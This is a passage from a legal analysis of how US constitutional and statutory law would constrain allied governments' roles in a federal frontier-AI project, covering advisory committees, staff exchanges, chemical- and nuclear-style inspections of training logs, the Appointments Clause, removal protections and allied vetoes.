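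Allied members would also draw salaries from their own governments. The Constitution bars anyone holding an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States from accepting payment from a foreign state without Congress's consent. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 219, separately bars public officials from acting as agents of certain foreign principals. In 1991 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) read both rules broadly enough to keep agents of foreign governments off federal advisory committees. It later retreated on the constitutional point, and its *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 219 to Representative Members of Federal Advisory Committees* (1999) reversed its view of the statute. OLC reasoned that people who sit on a committee to represent an outside interest owe their loyalty to that interest and do not serve the government. The 1999 opinion concerns representatives of private interests.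 Its reasoning applies at least as well to an official sent to represent Britain, but OLC did not address that case.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to control the many outside groups that advise federal agencies. Marchsteiner's Congressional Research Service report, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, explains that the act generally applies when at least one member of the group is not a federal employee, and that it requires balanced membership and open meetings. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), covers any board, panel or similar group that the President or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. It exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency, and those that advise the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director finds that national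 security prevents compliance. It has no exemption for foreign governments, so on a literal reading it would cover a board of allied governments that advised on the AI project.

The Office of Legal Counsel rejected the literal reading for bodies that governments create together. Its August 1979 opinion, *Applicability of Federal Advisory Committee Act and Federal Conflict of Interest Laws*, concerned a joint economic group with Japan. President Jimmy Carter and Prime Minister Masayoshi Ohira had agreed to form the group, with four members from each country. The Japan Center for International Exchange, which served as the Japanese secretariat, describes the members as leading private citizens in its history of the group, *Japan-US Economic Relations Group (Wisemen's Group)*.

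The act would have imposed duties on the Japanese members and let American officials control parts of the group's work. In the opinion, published three years later (Office of Legal Counsel, 1982), government lawyers refused to assume that Congress had intended this when it had not said so. They also wanted to avoid a constitutional dispute about the President's power over foreign relations.

An allied board's legal position therefore depends on how the United States creates it. If several governments establish the board by agreement and it advises all of them, officials can rely on the 1979 opinion. Their argument is much weaker if the Secretary of Energy sets up a committee to advise the Energy Department and then invites Britain and Japan to send members, because that committee would serve only the United States. The department would have to announce the committee in the Federal Register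 and justify closing any meeting that dealt with secret material.

Congress could remove the doubt by exempting the board in the statute that creates it. Officials could also consult each ally separately, because the Justice Department has advised that the act covers advice given by a group as a whole, not a collection of individual opinions. Either way, Americans who work for a joint board remain subject to US ethics rules. OLC concluded in 1979 that the staff director for the American members would be a government officer or employee under the conflict-of-interest laws.

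### Allied staff inside an agency

A board that meets a few times a year depends on what officials choose to show it, so an ally may prefer to have someone working inside the project. The Defense Department has clear authority to arrange this under 10 U.S.C. § 311. The Secretary of Defense may agree with a friendly government to exchange military and civilian staff, who fill positions in the host's defence ministry. The exchange need not be reciprocal, so Japan could send a specialist to the Pentagon without receiving an American in return. Both governments must accept each assignment, and each generally pays its own people.

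Under the section, the visitors also may not take an oath of allegiance to the host country or "hold an official capacity" in its government. A Japanese engineer could help a Pentagon team test a model but could not be the official who approves it for use.

Section 311 covers staff of foreign defence and security ministries, which leaves out many of the people an ally would want to send. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, which tests frontier models, is part of the British science department. The section also does not apply to the Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission. It lets Pentagon researchers work at private companies that support an ally's defence ministry, but it does not provide for placing allied researchers with American contractors.

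The Energy Department would have to use its own research powers, under which its laboratories already host foreign scientists, or ask Congress for an exchange programme. In 2024 Congress authorised a Pentagon pilot programme to teach officials from Australia, Japan and South Korea about nuclear deterrence. The programme, which ends on 31 December 2027, may include staff exchanges and is open to staff from foreign ministries as well as defence ministries. A statute on AI exchanges could follow this model by naming the eligible countries and ministries.

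### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Advisers and exchange staff are guests of the project, while inspectors visit a site to check whether a government has told the truth. The best American precedent for admitting inspectors to private premises is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997. It addresses a problem similar to one AI inspectors would face, because civilian chemical plants can switch to making weapons, just as a data centre that runs ordinary software can train a frontier model.

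The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members declare their relevant facilities each year, and an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, sends inspectors from its Technical Secretariat. The strictest rules apply to sites that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, which include substances that armies have used as weapons. Rules are looser for Schedules 2 and 3, and looser again for a residual category that includes many ordinary organic chemicals. Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) cites an estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that about 10,000 American sites could be open to inspection. Only a few dozen handled Schedule 1 chemicals, and most fell in the residual category.

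Any member can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any location in another member's territory, including sites unrelated to the chemical industry. The organisation's Executive Council can block a demand only if three-quarters of its members vote that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Yoo notes that the inspected country may take measures to protect sensitive installations and unrelated confidential data.

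| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the site | The Technical Secretariat | Another member government |
| Which sites | Declared facilities | Any location |
| Notice to a US owner | Within six hours of the Secretariat's notification, or as soon as possible afterwards | At a time the US authorities choose |
| If a US owner refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal search warrant |

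No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody has tested the American procedure for one. MacAskill's training ban would depend on similar inspections, because allies could not otherwise check a report that an American company was secretly training a model above the limit.

### The implementing act of 1998

The procedure in the table's last row comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now in the U.S. Code's title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The government must first ask the owner or the person in charge for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason".

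For a routine inspection, the government can then ask a judge for an administrative warrant without suspecting the owner of anything. Its sworn statement must show that the Convention is in force, that the site has to report data and is subject to routine inspection, and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedures. The statement must also describe what they will search and when. For the residual category and Schedule 3, it must show that the visit will not bring the year's total of routine inspections in the United States above 20. If the statement contains all this, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

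A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant. The judge must find probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the act, and the government must give the judge the requesting country's evidence or reasons. An ally's intelligence report might oblige the United States to admit inspectors under the Convention but be too weak or too secret to persuade an American judge. The Convention lets a member take account of its constitutional rules on searches but forbids it to use them to conceal a violation.

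Once a judge has authorised the inspection, wilfully obstructing it is unlawful. Under the U.S. Code, federal employees accompany the inspectors, and an FBI agent must join each visit except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The President can object to an individual inspector, for instance because the inspector poses a risk to national security or the country's economic well-being, and no court may review the objection.

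Inspections do not extend to research data unless the Convention requires it, and no sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. An AI statute that copied the first limit could exclude training logs, the records of how developers trained a model, which are among the things inspectors would most want to see. To keep the logs open to inspection, the agreement with the allies would have to list them expressly. The ban on sending samples abroad is easier to adapt, since inspectors could read the logs on American computers without taking copies home.

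The act also lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the visit "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Convention gives members no such general right to refuse, so a President who used this power could violate the Convention while complying with American law. Under a similar clause, allied AI inspectors could enter American facilities only as long as the President continued to agree.

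Even with these safeguards, Yoo argued that inspectors who search private American property exercise federal authority and so must be officers of the United States. The next section considers this objection.

### Nuclear inspections

The United States made a narrower promise to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the United States to accept inspections, because it was a recognised nuclear-weapon state. President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept them in 1967 to show other countries that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The Senate approved the resulting agreement as a treaty, and it took effect in 1980.

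The US safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers nuclear material in all American facilities except those associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The United States decides which facilities qualify, gives the IAEA a list and can later remove sites from it. The IAEA then chooses where to inspect, and it has usually inspected only a handful of the listed sites. An additional protocol, in force since 2009, gives inspectors access to more places and information but keeps the national security exclusion. Congress passed an act to implement the protocol in 2006, which includes provisions for consent and warrants.

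The nuclear agreement itself contains the exclusion, so the United States complies with the agreement when it leaves a weapons laboratory off the list. A President who blocks a chemical inspection under the 1998 act cannot rely on a similar exclusion in the treaty. Writing the exclusion into the agreement is more candid towards allies, but in an AI agreement it could leave them almost nothing to inspect. The government could plausibly call almost any frontier model significant for national security, and several of the laboratories in the Genesis Mission also work on nuclear weapons. Allies would need a list of the sites and records that the exclusion does not cover, and a rule that the United States cannot shorten the list alone.

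### Consent and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment is the main constitutional obstacle to inspections, but it does not protect the government's own sites. The executive branch can let visitors into property it controls, subject to any statute covering the site or information. Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, but the government still decides who may enter them. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 treats contractors at federal facilities as part of the host team, so they may accompany chemical inspectors if a federal employee leads the team.

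Private premises are different because the Fourth Amendment limits official inspections of them. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers businesses as well as homes. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the rule to federal workplace-safety inspectors, requiring a warrant if an employer refused them entry. The warrant could rest on a general inspection plan with neutral criteria, without evidence of a violation, and the administrative warrants of the 1998 act follow this pattern. The rule would also cover foreign inspectors, since American law would compel the owner to admit them and American officials would escort them to the premises.

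The Supreme Court allows some warrantless inspections of "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress has not regulated AI training in comparable detail, so a plan for allied inspections should not depend on this exception.

A treaty could not remove the warrant requirement, for the reason the Court gave in *Reid v. Covert*. When Congress debated the chemical inspections, one House bill that Yoo describes provided for warrants for challenge inspections but not for routine ones. The Senate's version also required them for routine inspections if the owner refused consent, and the final act adopted this stricter approach. This shows that Congress was cautious, but it does not prove that courts would require a criminal warrant for every unannounced visit to a data centre.

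A more basic reason legislation is necessary is that judges issue administrative warrants under statutes that authorise the inspection. Without such a statute, the government could ask only for an ordinary criminal warrant. Training a large model would not by itself justify one, since no federal statute makes it a crime.

### Two visits to examine training logs

In a hypothetical case, British and Japanese inspectors want to see the logs of a large training run funded by the Energy Department. Part of the run took place at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which the department owns and a contractor operates. The rest took place at a private company's data centre under a federal contract.

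The Oak Ridge visit could go ahead under a non-binding arrangement. The Secretary of Energy would approve it, and the department would tell the laboratory's operator to admit the inspectors. Federal staff would vet and escort them. No judge would be involved. Sharing the logs would be harder, because officials would have to check whether the inspectors needed clearances, whether the department needed an export licence, and whether the logs contained trade secrets belonging to companies that supplied software or data. A federal employee who discloses such secrets without legal authority may be committing a crime.

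Allied inspectors may not need a warrant to visit the data centre if the company's contract obliges it to open the run's records to them. *Zap v. United States* (1946) supports this. A Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect its records, and the Supreme Court held that the agreement waived any claim to privacy in business documents related to the contract. The Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. A clause that mentions only federal auditors would probably not cover foreign inspectors, so the department should name foreign inspectors in the contract from the start.

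The government cannot use contract clauses of this kind for every inspection regime. The 1998 act bars it from making anyone waive a constitutional right over chemical inspections as a condition of a federal contract. Congress could include the same protection in an AI statute, and companies would very likely ask for it. At a shared data centre, the operator can let inspectors into the building, but its consent may not cover another customer's files.

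If the contract does not provide for inspections and the company refuses them, the department could decline to renew the contract but could not send the inspectors in. Congress would first have to pass an act that identified the sites covered, allowed inspectors to examine training logs and provided for administrative warrants. The government could then obtain a warrant for a routine visit by showing that the act covered the data centre and that the inspectors had chosen it by neutral criteria.

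A visit based on suspicion would require more. If Congress had followed the chemical weapons model and Japan believed the company had hidden a second, unlicensed run, the US government would need a criminal warrant. To get one, it would need a law making the unlicensed run an offence and enough evidence to show a judge probable cause. Japan might have to show the judge intelligence it would rather keep secret.

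## Can a foreign official hold a seat, a vote or a command?

A foreign official can probably hold a voting seat on a federal AI board if the President appoints the official and can remove them at will, and if American officials can outvote or overrule them. The United States ran the Panama Canal under a board of this kind for 20 years. The executive branch believes that a President may also put American troops under a foreign commander for a particular operation. But Congress almost certainly could not give federal power to a board member whom an ally appoints and only that ally can dismiss.

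### Which positions are federal offices

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates officers of the United States and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior Officers". The clause gives foreign governments no power to appoint, so an ally cannot fill a federal office itself, but it can probably propose candidates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), the case law suggests that outsiders may help select an officer if the appointing official makes the final decision. The clause does not require officers to be American citizens.

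The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Buckley v. Valeo*, defining an officer as "any appointee exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". The case concerned the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court applied this test to the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The judges held career posts created by statute, and they took testimony, ruled on evidence and ran hearings much as a trial judge does. The Court held that they were officers even though the commission could review their decisions. It ordered a new hearing because staff, rather than the commissioners, had chosen the judge in the case. An allied member who helped decide which companies could use a federal model might likewise be an officer, even if the Secretary of Energy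 made the final decision.

In its 2007 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel treated a position as an office if it carried some of the federal government's sovereign power and was "continuing". Sovereign power includes authority to sign contracts, grant licences, spend public money and set terms for using government property. An officer need not have any discretion, so an allied official who held a shutdown key and used it only on US orders might still hold an office. Someone who only looks after government property may not be an officer. OLC cited an 1822 opinion in which Maine's highest court advised that an agent who protected timber on public land was not one. A Japanese engineer who kept the project's computers running would resemble the timber agent, but one who decided which laboratories could use them would probably exercise sovereign power.

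Temporary work often falls outside the clause. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners when the government asked was not an officer. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), it said the same of a merchant who valued imported goods in a single customs dispute, although the valuation bound both the importer and the government. But a temporary job can still be an office. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court treated a prosecutor as an officer even though the position would end with one investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service, OLC was more willing in a January 2025 opinion to find a new temporary position "continuing" if officers had historically performed its duties. A British scientist who settled one disputed safety test might fall outside the clause, but a British member with a standing seat would not.

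### When the Senate must confirm a member

Principal officers always need the Senate's consent. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court described inferior officers as those whose work is directed and supervised at some level by people the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The civilian judges on a Coast Guard appeals court were inferior officers because they could not give a final decision for the United States without other executive officers' permission.

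In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that inferior officers could not make the executive branch's final decision to cancel a patent. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the patent judges, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court left the judges in office but let the director of the patent office, whom the Senate had confirmed, review their decisions.

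An AI board could use the same structure. If the Secretary of Energy could reverse any vote, the members would probably be inferior officers, and Congress could let the President appoint the allied members without Senate confirmation. If the board's votes were final, the Senate would probably have to confirm every member, including the British and Japanese ones.

Some officials fall outside the clause because they do not act for the United States. In *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment* (2020), creditors challenged the appointment of a board that Congress had created to supervise the territory's finances. The President had appointed the board's members without Senate confirmation. The board could approve budgets and take Puerto Rico through a form of bankruptcy. The Court held that the board's members were not officers of the United States because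 their duties were primarily local. They acted for Puerto Rico, although a federal statute gave them their powers.

Supporters of MacAskill's plan could argue, by analogy with *Aurelius*, that a British delegate to an international AI organisation acts for Britain or the organisation. This argument is good while the organisation manages its own models, but weaker if the delegate votes on what American companies may do under American law. The analogy is also weaker because *Aurelius* drew on Congress's special power to create local governments for territories, and Congress has no equivalent power in dealings with allies.

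### The Panama Canal Commission

The Panama Canal Commission is the best precedent for allied votes inside a federal agency. In the Panama Canal Treaty of 1977, the United States agreed to hand over the canal to Panama at the end of 1999 and to run it until then with growing Panamanian participation. Congress created the Commission in 1979 as an executive branch agency, and the President exercised authority over it through the Secretary of Defense.

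The U.S. Code put the Panama Canal Commission under a nine-member board, with at least five Americans and the rest Panamanians. The treaty let Panama propose its members, but the President appointed them. The White House's *Appointments and Nominations to the Panama Canal Commission Supervisory Board* (1980) lists the first members. The four Panamanians were the head of the state water and electricity institute, a serving ambassador at large, a businessman who had been ambassador to Washington, and a lawyer. President Jimmy Carter sent only the five Americans to the Senate for confirmation.

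Under the Appointments Clause, the President could appoint the Panamanian members without Senate confirmation only if they were inferior officers or held no federal office. The statute called their position an "office" and required them to take an oath to perform its duties faithfully, which suggests that Congress saw them as officers. The government could have argued that they were inferior officers because the Commission answered to the President through the Secretary of Defense. Congress may require Senate confirmation for inferior officers too, so the confirmation of their American colleagues does not disprove this argument.

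Each member served at the President's pleasure. The United States had promised in the treaty to consult Panama before removing a Panamanian member on its own initiative, and to let Panama propose a replacement. These promises gave Panama some protection, but the President kept the power to remove members.

The board's voting rules kept the United States in control. Its five American members had to vote as the Defense Department's representative directed, so Panama's four members could not win a vote by splitting them. The rule bound even the three Americans who held no other government post, though Congress wanted them for their "independent perspective" and they were free to argue their own views. A quorum required a majority of the board, and most of the members present had to be American. If all nine attended, the Americans could win five to four, and if only five attended, at least three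 had to be American. The representative could also vote by written proxy for absent members, and from 1988 could use several proxies at once.

Panama still gained a good deal. Its members heard the Commission's business, questioned its managers and learned how to run the canal. They could also use their formal vote to put Panama's objections on record. An AI board with the same rules would suit allies that mainly wanted information and influence.

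No court decided whether the arrangement was constitutional, so it is unclear whether the Panamanians needed Senate confirmation, or whether the board would have been lawful without the directed votes and the American quorum. The precedent has weight because Congress and four Presidents accepted it, and the Senate had approved the treaty that described the board. But the Commission mostly maintained a waterway and collected tolls, and a court might be more cautious about giving an ally a vote on whether to release a model that could help design weapons.

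The Administrator, who ran the Commission, is a stronger example of a foreigner in federal office. Under the treaty, a Panamanian held the post from 1990. The President appointed the Administrator with the Senate's consent and could end the appointment at any time, so a foreign citizen lawfully ran an American agency on the same terms as many American officials.

### Officials who serve two governments

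The Foreign Emoluments Clause of the Constitution bars federal officeholders from accepting foreign pay or a foreign office without Congress's consent. This became a problem as the transfer of the Panama Canal approached. Panama wanted the Administrator of the US Panama Canal Commission to also lead its new Panama Canal Authority, so that one person could manage the change.

According to the U.S. Code, Congress consented in 1997 to the Administrator holding both posts, but allowed the Administrator to receive only travel and entertainment expenses from Panama. Congress also waived the registration law for foreign agents and parts of the conflict-of-interest laws, which would otherwise have restricted the Administrator's work for Panama.

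In a separate 1993 provision, recorded in the U.S. Code, Congress allowed Commission employees who were not American citizens to take paid civilian jobs with bodies affiliated with Panama's government. The Commission's ethics official and the Administrator had to approve each job.

Congress was less explicit about the board. Two of the first Panamanian members already worked for Panama, yet the section that created the board contains no express consent to this. In 1985 Congress provided a daily fee for members who held no paid office in either government. The wording implies that some members would have Panamanian salaries, and the US government could argue that Congress had tacitly accepted this.

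The drafters of an AI statute should provide for allied members explicitly. Nearly all of these members would draw salaries from their home governments. OLC's 1999 advice about representatives on advisory committees would not clearly protect a member with a binding vote, since that member would exercise federal power as well as speak for an ally. Congress could solve the problem by consenting to the salaries and exempting the members from the criminal ban on officials acting as foreign agents.

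### Members whom the President cannot remove

An ally would want assurance that the President could not dismiss its representative over a vote. Until recently, Congress could try to provide this by copying the protections given to members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. They served seven-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities.

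In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who must be able to remove subordinates in order to answer for what they do. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners.

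A federal AI board could not safely give an allied member a fixed term that the President had to respect, or let Britain block the removal of its own nominee. Such protections would be hardest to defend if the board regulated companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power. The Court did not define the outer limits of that power, so a board that only shared out time on federal computers might have a better case for protecting its members from removal.

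The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it more narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had not given the governor a chance to answer the charges. Neither ground would protect members of a new AI board much, because the board would have no comparable history and a right to be heard would only delay a removal.

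The Court did not settle in *Slaughter* whether Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers. In older cases, it had allowed such limits for some officers appointed by department heads. If the Secretary of Energy appointed the allied members, they might keep some protection from removal, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* makes it risky to base an international promise on that protection.

The Congressional Research Service thinks Congress could still require a minimum attendance or more than a simple majority before an agency acts. If a board had five American and four allied members and needed six votes to act, the American members would need at least one allied member's vote. That is close to an allied veto, so its legality also depends on the limits on delegation. The President could dismiss an allied member who refused to agree, but the board might then be unable to act until the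 member was replaced.

### Foreign command of American troops

American forces have served under foreign commanders, and the executive branch regards the choice of commander as the President's. The issue became partisan in the 1990s, when Republicans running for the House promised to keep American troops out of United Nations command. H.R. 3308, a 1996 bill, would have barred the Defense Department from spending money on forces under UN control if the operation's senior commander was a foreigner or an American who was not an active-duty officer.

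The bill exempted NATO operations and deployments that Congress specifically authorised. The President could also waive it by certifying, usually 15 days in advance, that UN control served national security, and by sending Congress a report on 11 subjects, including the chain of command and the plan for withdrawal.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996) concluded that the bill was unconstitutional. OLC accepted that Congress can create the armed forces and set general rules for them, but maintained that only the President, as commander in chief, can choose who directs them in the field. It also thought the bill would interfere with diplomacy, because an international mission may depend on the commander's nationality. OLC did not think the waiver made the bill constitutional, since Congress may not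 attach conditions to a power that belongs to the President alone. It also concluded that Congress could not achieve the same result by controlling funding.

Supporters of the bill also had constitutional arguments. Congress has express powers to raise armies, to make rules "for the Government and Regulation" of the forces, and to decide what the Treasury pays for. Supporters could add that American soldiers should take orders from people who answer to American institutions, and that a President who thought foreign command was necessary needed only to certify that it was and explain why. The bill did not become law, so no court had to decide who was right.

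In the same period, an Army medic, Michael New, refused to wear UN insignia for a deployment to Macedonia. Military courts upheld his conviction for disobeying orders and treated the lawfulness of the deployment as a political question.

OLC's main historical example was Ferdinand Foch, the French general who coordinated the Allied armies on the Western Front in 1918. President Woodrow Wilson agreed to put American forces under Foch, and the American commander, John Pershing, offered him everything the Americans had. But the precedent is weaker than these facts suggest, because the Allied agreement of April 1918 gave Foch only strategic direction. Each national commander kept tactical control and could appeal to his own government. That summer, Pershing resisted Foch's plan to divide the American army.

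The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) dealt with the Appointments Clause in a footnote to the opinion. It wrote that foreign commanders would perform specific military tasks at the President's request but "would not be serving in federal offices". That position is hard to reconcile with OLC's 2007 opinion, which listed command of military force among the sovereign functions that make a position an office. The two can be reconciled if the foreign command is temporary, because the 2007 opinion also requires an office to be a continuing position. Foch's appointment was for one war, and a UN commander serves for one mission.

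The North American Aerospace Defense Command fits this explanation less well. Its deputy commander is a Canadian who takes over when the American commander is absent, and the two countries have maintained the arrangement since 1958. The government could argue that the deputy holds a Canadian commission and a post in a binational organisation, not an American office. That may be right, but the argument depends on who employs the deputy rather than on how long the job lasts.

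For an AI project, these precedents would be most useful in military operations. A President could probably let a British officer direct American personnel in a joint cyber operation that used a Pentagon model. The precedents give little support for putting a British official in permanent charge of an Energy Department laboratory, because the President would not be choosing a commander in the field.

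### Do foreign inspectors exercise federal power?

In the essay on chemical weapons inspections, written before Congress passed the 1998 act, Yoo argued that the inspectors would be doing the work of federal officers. The bills then before Congress would require owners to admit the inspectors and would punish anyone who obstructed them. Once inside, the inspectors would decide what to examine, question staff and take samples. The Technical Secretariat would choose the sites, and no American official could review its choice. If the inspectors abused their power, the President could not dismiss them, and voters would have nobody to hold responsible.

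The Justice Department had answered this argument at Senate hearings in 1996, maintaining that the Appointments Clause applies only to people the federal government employs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) sets out the same position at length. It cites federal laws that rely on outsiders, including one under which private arbitrators decided disputes between pesticide makers. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1985 without mentioning the clause.

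Yoo replied that Congress could then avoid the clause whenever it liked. For example, it could have given the Federal Election Commission's powers to Common Cause, an advocacy group, or let the Brookings Institution, a think tank, order cuts in the federal budget. Yoo also argued that state officials who help enforce federal law are different, because they answer to American voters and usually act under powers that their own states gave them.

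In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) abandoned the employment requirement, deciding that a person can hold a federal office without being a federal employee. That removed the department's broadest answer to Yoo, but the same opinion could support a narrower one. OLC cited an 1899 House committee report, which found that members of a commission with power only to investigate and report were not officers. Chemical inspectors also collect and report facts, and they cannot fine a company or declare it guilty under American law.

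But OLC quoted an old English rule that a person holds an office when dealing with someone else's affairs "against his will, and without his leave". An inspector who enters a factory over the owner's objection fits that description fairly well.

The 1998 act addressed much of Yoo's concern, because its warrants and federal escorts leave legal compulsion to American officials. But the Technical Secretariat still selects the sites, so part of his objection remains. An AI inspection law would be safer if allied inspectors proposed sites and the Secretary of Commerce approved each visit before anyone sought a warrant.

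### The NAFTA trade panels

Foreign citizens have also reviewed decisions by American agencies. When the Commerce Department finds that imports are unfairly cheap or subsidised, and the International Trade Commission finds that they harm an American industry, the government can impose extra duties. A company normally challenges those findings in the US Court of International Trade. Under a 1988 agreement with Canada, and then under NAFTA, either side could instead send the dispute to a five-person panel from the two countries involved.

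Each country chose two panellists and the two countries agreed on the fifth, so a panel could have a foreign majority. The panel applied American law to the American agency's decision and could either uphold it or send it back to the agency, which then had to act consistently with the panel's ruling. No American court could review the result on ordinary legal grounds.

Critics said the panellists exercised the power of federal officers or judges without the required appointment. The best reply was that each panel heard one dispute and then dissolved. *Auffmordt* is a close precedent, because the merchant in that case also made a binding decision about customs duties and was not an officer. But the merchant only valued goods, whereas the panels decided whether federal agencies had followed the law.

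Congress sent constitutional challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington and provided a substitute procedure in case the critics were right that the panels' binding power was invalid. The President could then accept a panel's decision on behalf of the United States, and that acceptance would require the agency to follow it. President Ronald Reagan accepted all such decisions in advance by an executive order of December 1988.

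The courts never decided the main question. In *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* (1997), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. dismissed a challenge because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue. American lumber producers brought a stronger case in 2005 after panels ruled for Canada, but the United States and Canada settled the lumber dispute, and the court dismissed the case in 2006. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 kept the panels.

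An allied panel could review disputed safety findings for a federal AI project in the same way. To reduce the risk, Congress could form a new panel for each dispute and give its decision legal effect only if the Secretary of Energy accepted it. Accepting decisions in advance, as Reagan did, would give allies more certainty but leave an American official with less real responsibility for each decision.

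### A nine-seat AI board

Suppose Congress created a Joint AI Board inside the Energy Department to choose which training runs the department funds and when its laboratories release the resulting models. The board would not regulate private companies. The following rules, most of them taken from the Panama Canal Commission, would probably satisfy the Appointments Clause:

- The President appoints five American members with the Senate's consent.
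- Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands each propose candidates for one seat, and the President alone appoints the four allied members.
- The President can remove any member at any time, after consulting the ally concerned if there is time.
- The Secretary of Energy directs the American votes and can reverse any decision of the board.
- A quorum needs five members, and most of those present must be American.
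- Congress consents to the allied members' salaries from their own governments and exempts them from the foreign-agent rules.

The Secretary's power to reverse decisions would make the allied members inferior officers, so they would not need Senate confirmation. That power would also matter more to the board's legality than the rule on directed votes. Congress could probably let the American members vote independently, which would give the allies a chance of winning some votes, provided the Secretary could still overrule the result. Congress could also require the Secretary to give the allies written reasons for overruling a vote.

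| Change to the design | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain appoints its own member directly | Fails | Only the President, a court or a department head can appoint an inferior officer |
| Japan's member serves five years and the President cannot end the term early | Probably fails | *Slaughter* requires at-will removal of those who exercise executive power, with some doubt about inferior officers |
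| The Secretary cannot reverse the board | Fails unless the Senate confirms the allied members | Under *Arthrex*, inferior officers cannot make final decisions that no superior can review |
| Congress does not consent to the foreign salaries | Allied members probably cannot serve while their governments pay them | The Foreign Emoluments Clause |
| The President creates the board by executive order | Doubtful | The Constitution expects a law to establish offices, though the courts have not settled how specific the law must be |
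| Allied members hold five of the nine seats | Uncertain | The Secretary could still overrule them, but the Panama precedent depended on an American majority |

A challenge would most likely come from someone who lost money because of the board, such as a contractor whose training run it refused to fund. If the court found a defect, it might strike out only the defective provision and keep the board. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court removed the limit on review and left the patent judges in place. A court could similarly leave a Japanese member on the board but strike out the fixed term that Japan had negotiated as protection.

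## Can an ally be given a veto?

The United States can give an ally a veto over some steps in a federal AI project. A President may wait for allied consent before using a power that the law leaves to the President. But an agency usually needs Congress's permission before it lets an outsider decide a matter that Congress assigned to the agency. Congress can probably require allied consent before the project releases a model that the government owns. The constitutional risk is greater if the veto covers private companies or military operations.

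### A President who waits for consent

Suppose the President tells Britain and Japan that no federal model will go into public use until both agree. If the law leaves the timing to the President, this is not a delegation, because the President still makes the decision and can stop waiting at any time. Franklin Roosevelt made a similar promise in 1943, when he gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb.

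A President cannot wait for an ally's consent if a statute requires action. If Congress ordered the Energy Department to release a medical model by June, Japan's objection would not excuse a delay.

Some statutes also require the President to make a finding before acting. Under 3 U.S.C. § 301, the President can delegate statutory functions to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials, but the section does not mention foreign governments. A President could therefore wait for Japan's safety assessment and give it great weight, but could not let Japan make the finding.

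### An agency that requires consent

The rule for agencies comes from a dispute about telephone networks. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which network parts the established local companies must share with competitors. The FCC left much of that decision to state regulators, arguing that an agency may delegate its powers unless Congress forbids it.

In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that officials may normally delegate decisions to their subordinates but not to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", without affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The court reasoned that outside decision-makers make it unclear who is responsible and may pursue goals that differ from the agency's. Stephenson's *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023) credits the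 opinion with bringing order to case law that had seemed chaotic. The outside bodies in the case were American states, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a foreign government.

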